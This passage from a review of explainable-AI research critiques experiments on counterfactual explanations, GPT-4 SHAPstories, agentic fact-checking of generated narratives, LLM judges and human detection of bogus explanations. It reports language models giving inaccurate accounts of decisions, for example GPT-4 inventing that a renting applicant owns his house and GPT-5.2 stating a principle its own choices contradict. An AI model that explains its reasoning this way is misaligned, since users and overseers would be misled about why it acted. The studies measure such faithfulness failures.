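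In the first experiment, 177 people rated the explanations for 16 cases and then predicted the app's decisions on 16 others. They rated the counterfactual explanations as clearly more helpful, but their predictions did not differ significantly in accuracy between the two kinds (p = 0.71). This is better evidence than the original experiment provides that people can find an explanation more helpful without predicting more accurately, because they rated each explanation as they read it and still preferred the counterfactual ones when both kinds had nearly the same content.

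Familiarity with the subject affected accuracy more than the wording of the explanations did. Participants correctly predicted 66% of SafeLimit's decisions and 56% of ChemSafe's. For ChemSafe, that is about nine right answers out of 16, when guessing would give eight. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it's unclear whether the explanations helped at all, but they can't have taught people much about ChemSafe. What people already knew about alcohol probably explains much of the higher figure for SafeLimit.

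In two further experiments, both apps made the opposite decision in every case, and the explanations changed to match. For instance, participants might read that someone was over the limit because she had drunk little. This time they found the explanations less helpful, and made fewer accurate judgements, for SafeLimit than for ChemSafe. The SafeLimit explanations correctly described how the reversed app behaved but were wrong about alcohol, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms they were faithful but implausible. Participants rated explanations lower where they knew enough to see that they were implausible.

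### Deciding for oneself

One of Celar's results favours counterfactual explanations on an objective measure. When 173 participants imagined that the details were their own and decided whether they would drive, or handle the chemical, their decisions agreed with the app's more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. This held for both driving and the chemical, but only when the app's decisions were correct. This may be because people are better at using counterfactuals for their own choices, since they often think about how their own lives could have gone differently.

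The counterfactual group was about 15 percentage points more accurate on cases where it was safe to drive, but about 8 points less accurate on cases where it was not. It must therefore have been more willing to drive in both kinds of case. Its overall accuracy was still some 3 or 4 points higher because the gain was larger than the loss, but the wording mostly made people less cautious. That is not clearly an improvement for a drink-driving app, since the group also decided to drive more often when over the limit.

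### Better performance without better knowledge

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) found much larger benefits. In each of 12 rounds, participants chose how many leaves of five plants to feed a pack of imaginary animals called shubs. A model then calculated whether the pack grew or shrank. In the first experiment, growth increased with the amount of one plant, as long as the amounts of two others were within certain ranges. After every second round, all participants saw a summary of their recent choices, and half also saw counterfactuals, which were feeding choices that would have produced better results.

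Among the 39 people in the analysis, those given counterfactuals gradually learned to increase their packs of shubs, while everyone in the control group had the minimum of two by the last round. In the second experiment, with 43 people and a rule involving only two plants, some of the control group made progress, but the counterfactual group was well ahead from the fifth round on. Kuhl and colleagues take this as evidence that counterfactual explanations are effective, at least in this setting.

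The counterfactuals helped, but the control group received no explanation at all. Each counterfactual contained a better answer, which participants could copy in the next round. A plain tip to try more of one plant and less of another might have worked as well. The comparison is therefore evidence for giving people this information, but not for presenting it as a counterfactual.

Participants' ability to say which plants mattered also differed from their ability to feed the shubs well. In the first experiment, the counterfactual group was better at identifying the important plants, averaging 3.0 matches to the correct answer against the control group's 1.9. In the second, the averages were 3.2 and 3.0, with no reliable difference, although the counterfactual group fed its shubs much more successfully. Kuhl and colleagues suspect that the measure was too crude, since everyone in the counterfactual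 group had identified the most important plant, compared with only 57% of the control group. This is reasonable, but some people may also have fed the shubs well by following the examples without working out the rule.

Explanations can also increase people's sense of understanding without helping them predict what a system will do. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Participants received contrastive rules, which give the condition that led to one piece of advice rather than another, contrastive examples, or no explanation. The rules helped people identify the feature behind the advice and increased their sense of understanding. But neither kind of explanation helped them predict what the app would advise, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. Kuhl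 and colleagues add that people's ratings of how understandable the system was did not correlate with any objective measure of performance.

A person could know the decisive feature and still predict badly. For example, someone may learn that planned exercise affects an insulin dose without learning by how much.

Kuhl and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and earlier disappointing ones partly to engagement. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues (2009), people studied a series of explanations about abstract features and took a test at the end. Participants in the Alien Zoo could try something, see what happened and try again. This may well have helped, but the KIT students also had half an hour to explore freely, and those who explored more did not learn more. The Alien Zoo counterfactuals also had the advantage of leading straight to the participants' goal.

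### From the model to the world

A counterfactual explanation can be correct about a model and still mislead people about things outside the model. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked participants to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI, and a second learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom's salary was below £30,000. A third group also read counterfactual explanations of the prediction, one for each of nine features. According to one, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

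Such a statement could easily be true of a model, because most models learn correlations. Well-paid people may be more likely to have plants in their offices or to rent penthouse apartments (another of the nine features), but buying a plant will not increase Tom's salary.

For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with that feature to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it. In the first experiment (93 people), those who had read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups (both p < 0.001). Their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed beliefs about causes more than beliefs about correlations. Recommendations about education and public versus private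 employers hardly changed, probably because most people already believed that these affect salary.

A second experiment, with 271 people, produced the same main result and tested a correction. Half of each group read a note saying that a factor linked to higher salaries doesn't necessarily cause them. In the two groups that had heard about the AI system, the note also said that such systems learn correlations. In the group that had read counterfactual explanations, it added that these were only about correlations too. People who had read both the counterfactuals and the note gave weaker recommendations than those who had read the counterfactuals alone (p = 0.01). Their recommendations did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction.

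This result is encouraging for such a simple measure, but participants saw the note again just before answering, and people using a real system might soon forget it. Tešić and Hahn also had no group that saw causal explanations, so their experiments show that counterfactual explanations can have this effect, but not that it is unique to them. Reading that the system predicted a low salary "because Tom does not own an office plant" might mislead people just as much, or more.

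### What the results jointly support

There is only weak evidence that counterfactual explanations help people predict a system better than causal explanations do. Neither experiment that directly compared the two on this task found a reliable difference, and the one advantage of counterfactual explanations for people's own decisions came with a loss of caution. The evidence that people like counterfactual explanations more is considerably stronger. A researcher who collected only ratings would probably conclude that counterfactual explanations are better, but high ratings give little reason to expect better predictions.

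Compared with no explanation, explanations helped a little for SafeLimit and a lot in the Alien Zoo, but not for the insulin app. A plausible reading is that the benefit depends on how much usable information an explanation adds to what people already have. These separate experiments did not test this, since none varied the form and the information independently.

Even a large improvement in users' predictions would not mean that they knew how the system worked. SafeLimit's users could do reasonably well by remembering that four units were often too many, without knowing the Widmark equation. This is enough for many purposes, since a driver deciding whether to have another glass needs to know whether it would put her over the limit, and the formula would add little to that.

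Being able to predict a classifier's labels is not enough for someone who wants to know why it made a mistake. A person could correctly predict "lighthouse" for a series of towers against clear skies without knowing what about the cloud in another image led to the label "missile".

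## Whether generated stories improve comprehension

Most explanations in the prediction experiments mentioned a single feature. A loan-scoring model may use 20 features for each decision, and few people can make sense of 20 numbers at once. In another survey, Martens and colleagues tested whether people understood such numbers better from GPT-4's SHAPstories than from the usual chart. This survey included questions with right and wrong answers, unlike the one about misclassified photographs.

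### How SHAP divides a prediction

To see how SHAP calculates each feature's contribution, suppose a lender's model gives 70 points to a reference applicant who has a job and money in his account. It gives 60 to someone who differs only in being unemployed, 50 to someone who differs only in being overdrawn, and 20 to someone who is both.

The last applicant scores 50 points below the reference, and SHAP divides this difference between two features. If unemployment comes first, it lowers the score by 10 points and the overdraft then lowers it by 40. If the overdraft comes first, it lowers the score by 20 points and unemployment then lowers it by 30. SHAP averages over the two orders, which gives −20 for unemployment and −30 for the overdraft.

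With n features, the contribution of feature i is

φ_i = Σ w(S) · [f(S and i) − f(S)], where w(S) = |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are known. The weights average over all possible orders of the features. The contributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting score. The starting score is usually an average over many cases.

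To generate a SHAPstory, Martens and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the dataset, an explanation of SHAP, the model's prediction, whether it was correct, and a table with each feature's value and SHAP contribution. They asked it for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made this prediction. GPT-4 had to use only the features with the largest contributions and end with a summary.

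### The credit-scoring survey

In the survey, 68 people from a general audience took the role of a bank employee and answered questions about a model's credit decisions. They answered each of four questions twice, once with a SHAPstory and once with a SHAP plot, a chart of the contributions.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which one-sentence summary best describes why the applicant got this assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% | 0.000 |
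| 2. How would an increase or decrease in two features probably affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% | 0.029 |
| 3. Which statement corresponds to the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% | 0.237 |
| 4. Which decision would you make for a bank that accepts only clients with high creditworthiness? | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0.500 |

For question 4, "correct" means only that the participant made the same decision as the model. Martens and colleagues conclude that SHAPstories summarise AI decisions more accurately and help people understand them.

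The largest difference, on question 1, is also the easiest to explain without assuming that participants understood the model. Every SHAPstory was supposed to end with a summary, so participants could look for the answer that resembled it. With the plot, they had to summarise it themselves first. This is a real advantage of stories, but the question tests whether people can recognise a paraphrase. Question 3 also tests reading, and the stories had no significant advantage there.

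Question 2 is the closest to a test of the model, since it asks about a changed input. Martens and colleagues say that the correct answers to the first three questions are based on the model's behaviour, but they don't say whether they changed the two features and ran the model again. If they took the answers from the SHAP values, Question 2 is also a reading question, only a harder one. Participants could also have answered it with common sense, for example that larger savings make a borrower safer. The evidence is fairly weak in any case, since a two-sided version of the same test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

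On question 4, 30 of the 68 participants agreed with the model in each format, slightly fewer than the 34 expected by chance. The researchers suggest that people can understand a model's reasons and still decide differently. That is true, and this question makes it easy to do so, because a bank that accepts only highly creditworthy clients may turn down someone whom the model rates as good enough. Whether participants agreed with the model on this question therefore doesn't measure how well they understood it.

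Each of the eight questions was about a different loan, which complicates all four comparisons. The 83.8% and the 33.8% come from questions about two different applicants, each with a separate set of possible answers, and one set may have been harder to tell apart. The 50-point difference is far too large to be due to chance among 68 people, but the loans could explain part of it. Showing the first loan as a story to half of the participants and as a plot to the other half would have solved this.

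The survey also doesn't show that people need a story. A SHAP plot is a weak baseline for people who have probably never seen one. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, distinguish narratives from descriptions, which only list the important features in words. A description such as "the main reasons were an overdrawn account and unemployment" might have done as well as the story on question 1, and participants would have read it faster.

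Participants took 10.6% longer on average to answer with a story than with a plot, although the difference was not significant. Yet 72.1% favoured the stories for speed. People who took longer over a story were significantly more likely to be right, and Martens and colleagues argue from this that the extra time improved accuracy. The relationship was not significant for plots, but the two estimates are almost identical (0.00059 per second for stories and 0.00061 for plots), so there is no sign that time spent on a story was more useful than time spent on a plot.

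In a separate survey, 36 data scientists saw the stories along with the SHAP values. Only 38.9% agreed that the stories made them more confident in their understanding, but 91.7% expected the stories to make a general audience more confident. Five complained that the stories contained assumptions that were not necessarily correct, and one wrote that a story was "postulating beyond the facts".

### The tenant who owned a house

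The paper's example of a loan story contains a clear mistake. The table describes a 27-year-old man who is unemployed, has a negative account balance, and rents his home. GPT-4, using "they" for the applicant, wrote that they "reside in their own house". The table also lists "Property: real estate", which GPT-4 may have combined with the entry about his housing.

In the story, GPT-4 also wrote that the applicant had recently taken out a loan of 750 Deutsche Marks for education, but in the table this appears to be the loan he was applying for, which the model predicted he should be denied.

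Both details are plausible, so a reader without the table would have no reason to question them. A reader with the table could find the first mistake in seconds, but only by checking a sentence that gives no hint of being wrong. Comprehension questions would not reveal the mistake either if the researchers took the correct answers from the story. For example, a participant who chose "the applicant owns his home" as the statement matching the story would be marked correct.

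The mistake also affects prediction. A reader who thinks the applicant already owns his house can't use the story to work out what the model would do if the applicant bought one. If the model favours homeowners, the reader will also underestimate how much the applicant's score could improve.

### Checking a story against its source

He and Martens (2026) automate this kind of checking in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. A language model extracts four things from a story: the features it mentions, how it ranks their importance, whether each one raised or lowered the prediction (the sign), and the value of each. A simple program then compares these with the SHAP table. In one example, about a student's exam result, the story had the wrong value for how often the student went out, the wrong sign for weekend drinking, and the wrong order of importance for going out and past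 failures.

For M stories with n features each, the accuracy for rank, sign or value is

accuracy = (1/(M·n)) · Σ 1[x = x\* or the story gives no x],

where x is the item extracted from the story and x\* is the item in the table. A missing value counts as correct, so a story with "many absences" can't be wrong about the number. This is sensible, since a story need not repeat every figure, but it makes vague stories look good. On the other hand, one mistake in the ranking usually counts twice because two features swap places.

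He and Martens tested the method on 100 stories about cases from five datasets. They generated the stories four times with a DeepSeek model and kept the worst set, to leave more room for improvement. In this set, 90.0% of the ranks, 95.8% of the signs and 99.0% of the values were correct. Still, 31 of the 100 stories contained at least one error.

They then built an agentic system, in which several language models with different tasks pass text to each other. One model extracted the items, the program reported the type of each error (for example, that a feature's sign was wrong), and another model rewrote the story. In the best version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both tasks, the number of stories with reported errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. (It began at 30 and not 31 because the extraction itself varied between runs.)

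The system measures its own success imperfectly, because some of the errors it reported were mistakes by the extracting model, particularly when a story used words such as "slightly" and "minor" that don't clearly rank two features. The rewriting model sometimes removed an error report by making the ranking explicit, which improved the story's clarity more than its accuracy. He and Martens reduced the extraction mistakes by taking a majority vote among five language models.

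Two of He and Martens's results suggest that the remaining errors tend to make stories more believable. In one student's SHAP table, a lack of family support raised the prediction of success, but the DeepSeek model wrote that it lowered the prediction, as most people would expect. When the researchers added another model to improve the stories' coherence, rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0%, and 28 stories still had reported errors after two revisions. The added model sometimes recommended grouping similar features to improve the flow, or reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense.

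In *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) did something similar for counterfactual explanations. A small language model wrote three drafts about each counterfactual, and a second model compared them and merged them into one story. In their example, one draft treated age as relevant although it hadn't changed, and the second model left that claim out.

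The strictest score is the share of stories in which every changed feature had the right value before and after the change. For predictions of people's income, the smallest model scored 48.5% alone and 98.0% when a larger model merged its drafts. But the larger model scored 98.8% alone, so merging was not necessary. For predictions of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, the larger model scored 62.5% alone and 78.0% when merging the small model's drafts. This is better evidence for the method, although the small model scored 74.0% alone.

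Giorgi and colleagues had the model fill in a structured list of feature changes next to its story, and they checked the list rather than the story's sentences. They assumed that a model that filled in the list correctly had also understood the story. But a model could list "housing: rent" correctly and still write that the applicant owns his home. Extracting the items from the prose, as He and Martens do, is a better check for this kind of error.

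Checks of a story's style can't replace these. Cedro and Martens found that text that repeats itself without explaining anything can match or beat real explanations on common measures of word choice and predictability. They propose seven new measures, including one for how much less predictable a text becomes when its sentences are shuffled. That measure helps distinguish a connected story from a list, but a connected story can still get the facts wrong.

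Their own illustration shows how easily this could happen. They present a credit decision as SHAP values and as a narrative in which an applicant's youth and rented home count in her favour and her loan amount counts against her. The narrative ends with the prediction "Good Credit Risk", but the caption calls it a prediction of high credit risk. If the caption is right, the narrative reads smoothly even though every influence in it has the wrong sign.

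### Agreement with SHAP is not yet faithfulness

A story about SHAP values can be wrong because GPT-4 misreports the values or because the values misrepresent the model. The checks above cover only the first kind of error. He and Martens acknowledge that their measure assumes the SHAP explanation is fully faithful to the model.

A story can pass every check for feature, rank, sign and value and still lead to a wrong prediction. For the applicant with 20 points, a story in which unemployment lowered his score by 20 points would agree perfectly with SHAP. A reader might then expect him to reach 40 points if he found a job, but the model would give him 50. SHAP's arithmetic is correct, but the two features interact, and a single number for each feature can't show how.

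A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem because it states what the model does with one changed input. But the stories usually add a reason, as the CFstories did. In the income example, the merged story says that being married and having a white-collar job work together to provide financial stability. Giorgi and colleagues checked the two feature changes but not this reason. They could have checked at least part of it, because the model was a decision tree with at most four levels, small enough for a person to see whether the two features interact.

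### Five tasks with language models as judges

Even an accurate text may not help anyone do anything. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five tasks and 2,730 judgments. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, told to answer like someone with a limited background in statistics, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

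The model to be explained predicted a French household's weekly electricity consumption from its consumption in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. For one week in November 2009, SHAP's starting value was 177.37 kWh. The time of year added 24.03, while consumption six weeks earlier subtracted 13.50, the previous week's 11.75, and the other six features together 0.70. The prediction was 175.44 kWh.

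The same two language models wrote explanations of such predictions for 60 weeks, in at most six bullet points. The explanations restate the main SHAP values in plain language and include guidance on how far to trust the prediction, so they are closer to Cedro and Martens's descriptions than to stories. In every comparison below, the judges had the SHAP values, with or without the text.

| Task | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Confidence without text (1–5) | Confidence with text (1–5) |
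|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the prediction's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| The same, with a placebic control | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebic: 45.8%) | 3.81 | 3.95 (placebic: 3.90) |
| Say whether the prediction would rise, fall or stay similar after feature changes | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate the error after studying five solved examples, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
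| Recognise a prediction from abnormal inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

The texts did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the first four tasks, and the judges did significantly worse with them on the fifth. Lukassen and colleagues call this a gap between quality and usefulness, because texts of this kind had scored highly for plausibility and coherence in their earlier work.

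The null results are weak evidence that the text has no effect. For the feature changes, the odds of a correct answer were 1.37 times as high with the text as without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 2.37. This is compatible with a small loss or a substantial gain. The researchers also tested whether the effect was too small to matter, and could not show this for any of the tasks.

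Three of the tasks are also odd tests of an explanation, because they ask judges to estimate a prediction's error. To do that, a judge has to guess how much electricity the household really used, which an explanation of the model can't reveal. Only the task with the feature changes asked judges to predict what the model would do. The judges estimated errors poorly in every condition. In the first two tasks, 29 of the 60 errors were "medium", so always answering "medium" would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the judges were. Their instructions warned them against safe middle answers, which may have lowered their accuracy.

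For the placebic control, the judges read an explanation written for a different week, which carried no information about the prediction they were shown. Compared with no text, confidence was significantly higher with the real text (p = 0.002) and higher with the placebic text, but not quite significantly (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of text (p = 0.12). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of a text raises confidence, whatever its content.

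The evidence for this is thin, though it may be right. The real text had the larger effect, and the difference may exist even though it wasn't significant. The effect was also small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and adding a text did not significantly raise confidence in the first task, where the judges faced the same question. It is more striking that explanations containing another week's numbers did not detectably reduce accuracy. The judges either ignored the texts' content or relied on the SHAP values when the two disagreed.

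The most worrying result came from the fifth task. Lukassen and colleagues replaced the earlier weeks' consumption with extreme figures, very low in the cold season and very high in the warm one, and had new explanations written for the resulting predictions. The explanations described the new SHAP values without mentioning that anything was wrong, and the judges noticed half as many of the bad predictions. An explanation could therefore match the SHAP values and still mislead users by omitting the problem.

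However, the judges also became less suspicious of normal predictions. They wrongly called 5.0% of these unreliable without the text, and 1.7% with it. A standard way to separate a general tendency to trust from the ability to tell good predictions from bad ones is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of bad predictions called unreliable, F is the share of normal ones called unreliable, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. This gives about 1.12 without the text and 1.09 with it. The texts seem to have made the judges more trusting in general, and left their ability to tell the difference about where it was.

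The wording of the texts may be partly responsible. The researchers asked for explanations that included how much confidence to place in the prediction, and the published example ends with advice to "reasonably trust the prediction", with a margin of 25 kWh. The household actually used 208.20 kWh that week, almost 33 kWh more than predicted. A judge who became more trusting after reading this may just have been following the advice.

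It's hard to say what people would have done. Lukassen and colleagues think the gap could be larger for human readers, who may be more easily impressed by fluent text. But people are also worse than language models at reading a table of SHAP values. GPT-4o could get everything it needed from the numbers, so a text that repeated them added little. The bank survey's participants struggled with the plots, so the text may have been the only version they could use.

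### When a model explains itself

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They studied self-explanations, in which a language model answers a question and then explains its answer. Their observers were five language models, so this is not direct evidence about people either.

They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. An observer saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a similar question that differed in at most two features. It did this once without the model's explanation and once with it. There were 7,000 such pairs of questions, which came from seven real datasets. The researchers' measure is

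normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, it would remove a third of the errors, a normalised gain of 33%. Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%.

This contradicts the electricity findings less than the titles of the two papers suggest. Mayne's observers had only an answer before they read the explanation, whereas Lukassen's judges already had the SHAP values on which the text was based. On the one electricity task that asked judges to predict the model's behaviour, accuracy rose by 4.6 points, which is within the range that Mayne and colleagues found. Mayne and colleagues had thousands of questions, enough to detect a gain of this size, but the electricity study's 60 weeks were too few.

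Despite the average gain, about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car drive on, and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle was reasonable and easy to apply, so every observer that believed it predicted the second choice incorrectly.

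To test whether any sensible explanation would produce the same gain in prediction, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The models' own explanations produced larger gains in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

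The advantage is consistent, but replacement explanations, written by models that did not make the decision, still gave observers about nine-tenths of the gain. This may be because the models judge heart disease or staff turnover in much the same way, so one model's reasons are largely true of another. Or a sensible explanation may remind observers which features usually matter, whichever model wrote it.

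## Whether people notice an explanation that is not the model's reason

Mayne and colleagues used language models as observers. Several experiments with people come close to testing whether a reader can tell when an explanation isn't the model's reason, but most measured something slightly different.

Readers need separate abilities to notice that a model's answer is wrong, that its explanation contradicts itself, and that the explanation is not why the model gave that answer. A reader can see that "missile" is the wrong label for a lighthouse, and that neither the cloud story nor the tower story contradicts itself, without knowing which feature the classifier responded to. The conclusions an experiment can support therefore depend on what the researchers used as the truth.

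### Invented reasons for Eurovision results

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "bogus explanations" for text that sounds plausible but has no connection with how an AI works. In the experiment, 80 people judged whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last, using the artist's name, the country, the lyrics and a 20-second clip. They then saw predictions from an AI that had supposedly learned from names, countries and lyrics, and could change their answers. Half also read an explanation of each prediction.

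The researchers made up the AI's predictions, which were right for half of the songs and disagreed with the participant on about half. For each explanation, they picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain the prediction. Every explanation was false because no AI had made the predictions.

Participants in both groups switched to the AI's answer in only 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Ten people without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven people with explanations, and the difference in willingness to switch was not significant. The AI disagreed with each person on about five songs, so 8% means fewer than one switch for every two people. Even if the explanations had made people suspicious, the switching rate could hardly have fallen further. Spillner and colleagues suspect that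 people rarely switched because they had become attached to their first answers.

On a trust questionnaire scored from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 for people who saw explanations and −0.55 for those who didn't. The researchers see a mismatch, since people with explanations reported more trust in the AI but followed it slightly less. Only 31 people completed the questionnaire, so this is more a hypothesis for a larger study to test than a result.

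Of the 23 people who said in written comments how plausible they found the explanations, only two called them implausible, and one noticed that explanations of different songs contradicted each other. Nobody mentioned that ChatGPT sometimes gave reasons the AI could not have had. In one explanation, it praised a singer's "emotive delivery" and the song's "upbeat tempo", although the AI supposedly worked from text alone. Participants could listen to a clip of the song, which may have made the comment about its tempo sound right.

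A careful reader could have used this clue without knowing anything else about the AI. But the researchers asked people only what the AI's answers were based on and how plausible the explanations seemed. They didn't ask whether the explanations were genuine, so some people may have had doubts that they never wrote down. The study also had no true explanations to compare with the false ones, though Spillner and colleagues planned to add these in a later study.

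### Explanations without content

Unlike a bogus explanation, which gives a specific but false reason, a placebic explanation is worded like a reason but gives none. For the lighthouse, a placebic explanation might be that the classifier chose "missile" because its analysis of the photograph pointed to that label. According to Spillner and colleagues, Eiband and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of placebic explanations on trust in intelligent systems* that such text can affect trust about as much as a real explanation.

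This suggests that an explanation's form can be enough to change how much people trust a system. It is weaker evidence about whether people can recognise a false reason, because a placebic explanation doesn't contain one. A person could notice that the text explains nothing and still think better of the system for offering an answer.

Later results vary. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which placebic explanations increased trust if people thought a human had written them, but not if they thought a machine had. In another, placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation. In the same researchers' earlier work on chess puzzles, people did significantly better on tests after actionable explanations than after placebic ones. The content of an explanation seems to matter more when people have to use it.

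People can also react to explanations that are plainly bad. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared meaningful explanations with random ones for classifiers of high, medium and very low accuracy. Neither kind increased reported trust. With the medium-accuracy classifier, however, people's behaviour showed the most trust when the explanations were meaningful and the most mistrust when they were random. The researchers call the random explanations nonsensical, so people may simply have noticed that they made no sense. ChatGPT's Eurovision explanations were also random underneath, but they read well.

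### Asking people to rate faithfulness

Aziz (2026) asked the question more directly in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland. Eight participants saw 100 hate speech classifications made by BERT, a language model. They saw each classification in four versions: with the label alone, with an explanation by GPT, with an explanation GPT gave after receiving BERT's label, and with an explanation GPT gave after receiving both the label and SHAP scores for the words. They rated each version from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness.

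Participants rated all of GPT's explanations higher than the bare label. Their faithfulness ratings barely correlated with Aziz's measure of true faithfulness (r below 0.03). Their trust ratings for explanations of BERT's wrong decisions were 96% to 98% as high as for explanations of its right ones. The SHAP scores made explanations seem slightly more faithful but did not help participants identify the faithful ones.

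Aziz measured true faithfulness using HateXplain, a dataset in which human annotators marked the words that justified each label. BERT may have relied on other words. If so, this measure would count an explanation as unfaithful for listing exactly the words BERT used, and as faithful for listing the annotators' words even if BERT had ignored them.

The low correlation means that participants' ratings did not follow the annotators' reasons. This is a little surprising, since one would expect people to find other people's reasons convincing. The explanations may have been too similar in quality for the ratings to vary much. Because the thesis had eight raters and a doubtful standard of truth, it adds little to the evidence that people can't recognise unfaithful explanations, although that conclusion may well be right.

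### Finding the step that mattered

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before giving an answer, and readers often treat this text as a record of how the model reached it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people could identify which earlier step had influenced a later one, using the model itself to determine the correct choice.

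They treated each sentence as a step. To find out whether step s_c influenced a later step s_t, they deleted s_c, kept all the other steps before s_t, and had the model write the next step again. In their notation, q is the question and M is the model's next step, and s_c influences s_t if and only if

M(q, s_1, …, s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s_1, …, s_{t−1} without s_c),

where ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. This does for a text roughly what blurring a segment does for a photograph. The researchers removed randomness from the model's output, so that only the deletion could change the next step. Another language model rated how similar the old and new steps were on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers counted 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and left out everything in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

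The texts came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which had both correctly solved the same 15 school-level maths problems. Each test question showed the text up to a target step, with four earlier steps marked as options. Only one of the four changed the target step when deleted, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of the step that the model wrote after the deletion.

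Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered all 50 questions, with bonuses for the highest scores. On average, they got 29.0% right, about two more questions than they would have by guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who spent longer on a question were no more likely to get it right.

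Majority votes did somewhat better. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, and that option was correct on 10 of the 25 (40%). (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions but would fit 10 out of 24.) Across the whole test, the most popular option was also correct 40% of the time. If that covers all 50 questions, it was correct on 20, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from guessing, and guessing would do this well less than 2% of the time. Levy and colleagues call the consensus "a shared illusion", which seems too strong, but a majority that is wrong on 60% of the questions is still a poor guide to the model.

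Accuracy also differed greatly between the two models, which the average doesn't show. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's texts, well above chance, and only 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 result is about five standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing, so participants must have had some idea of which steps mattered, and for Qwen-3 that idea misled them.

Individual scores on DeepSeek-R1's texts had a standard deviation of 16.6 percentage points. With about 25 questions per person, chance alone would produce about 10 points, so some people were probably better at the task than others. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the failure as universal.

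### What deleting a step can establish

The example questions suggest what participants were looking for. In one, DeepSeek-R1 works out the price of 16 glasses when every second glass costs 60% of the normal $5. The target step is "Wait, is that right?" Most people chose the step that calculates the discounted price as $3, but the correct option was the opening words, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted those words, the model stated the total instead of questioning it.

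The researchers' point is that most readers would regard "Okay, let's see" as filler. People look for the step that supplies a fact or a number, but the model's next sentence can depend on a phrase that supplies neither. A reader might say that the model stopped to check its work because the discount was tricky, but that explanation, though sensible, failed the test.

But the test doesn't always show which information the model used. In another question, Qwen-3 writes that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and later uses this to multiply 20 by 4. Most people chose the sentence about Charleston, which was wrong according to the answer key. However, the model had repeated that sentence just before the target step, so deleting the first copy removed no information. Participants misjudged the effect of the deletion, but they may still have been right about what the model used.

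A changed step also doesn't always mean that the reasoning changed. In a question about profits, the target step was "Let me write that down step by step", and after the deletion the model began the calculation immediately. If a model is almost equally likely to continue either way, a trivial edit may determine which continuation it writes. Someone who wants to know why the model reached its answer may not care about this kind of influence.

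These problems make the 29% harder to interpret, but they don't fully account for it. The instructions asked which deletion would change the target step, which is what the researchers measured, and the hint gave participants part of the result. Levy and colleagues tested whether people can predict the effects of a change inside the model's own text, and people mostly couldn't. Participants had to construct an explanation themselves, though, so the study didn't test whether they could judge a finished one as true or false.

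### Judging whether an answer is right

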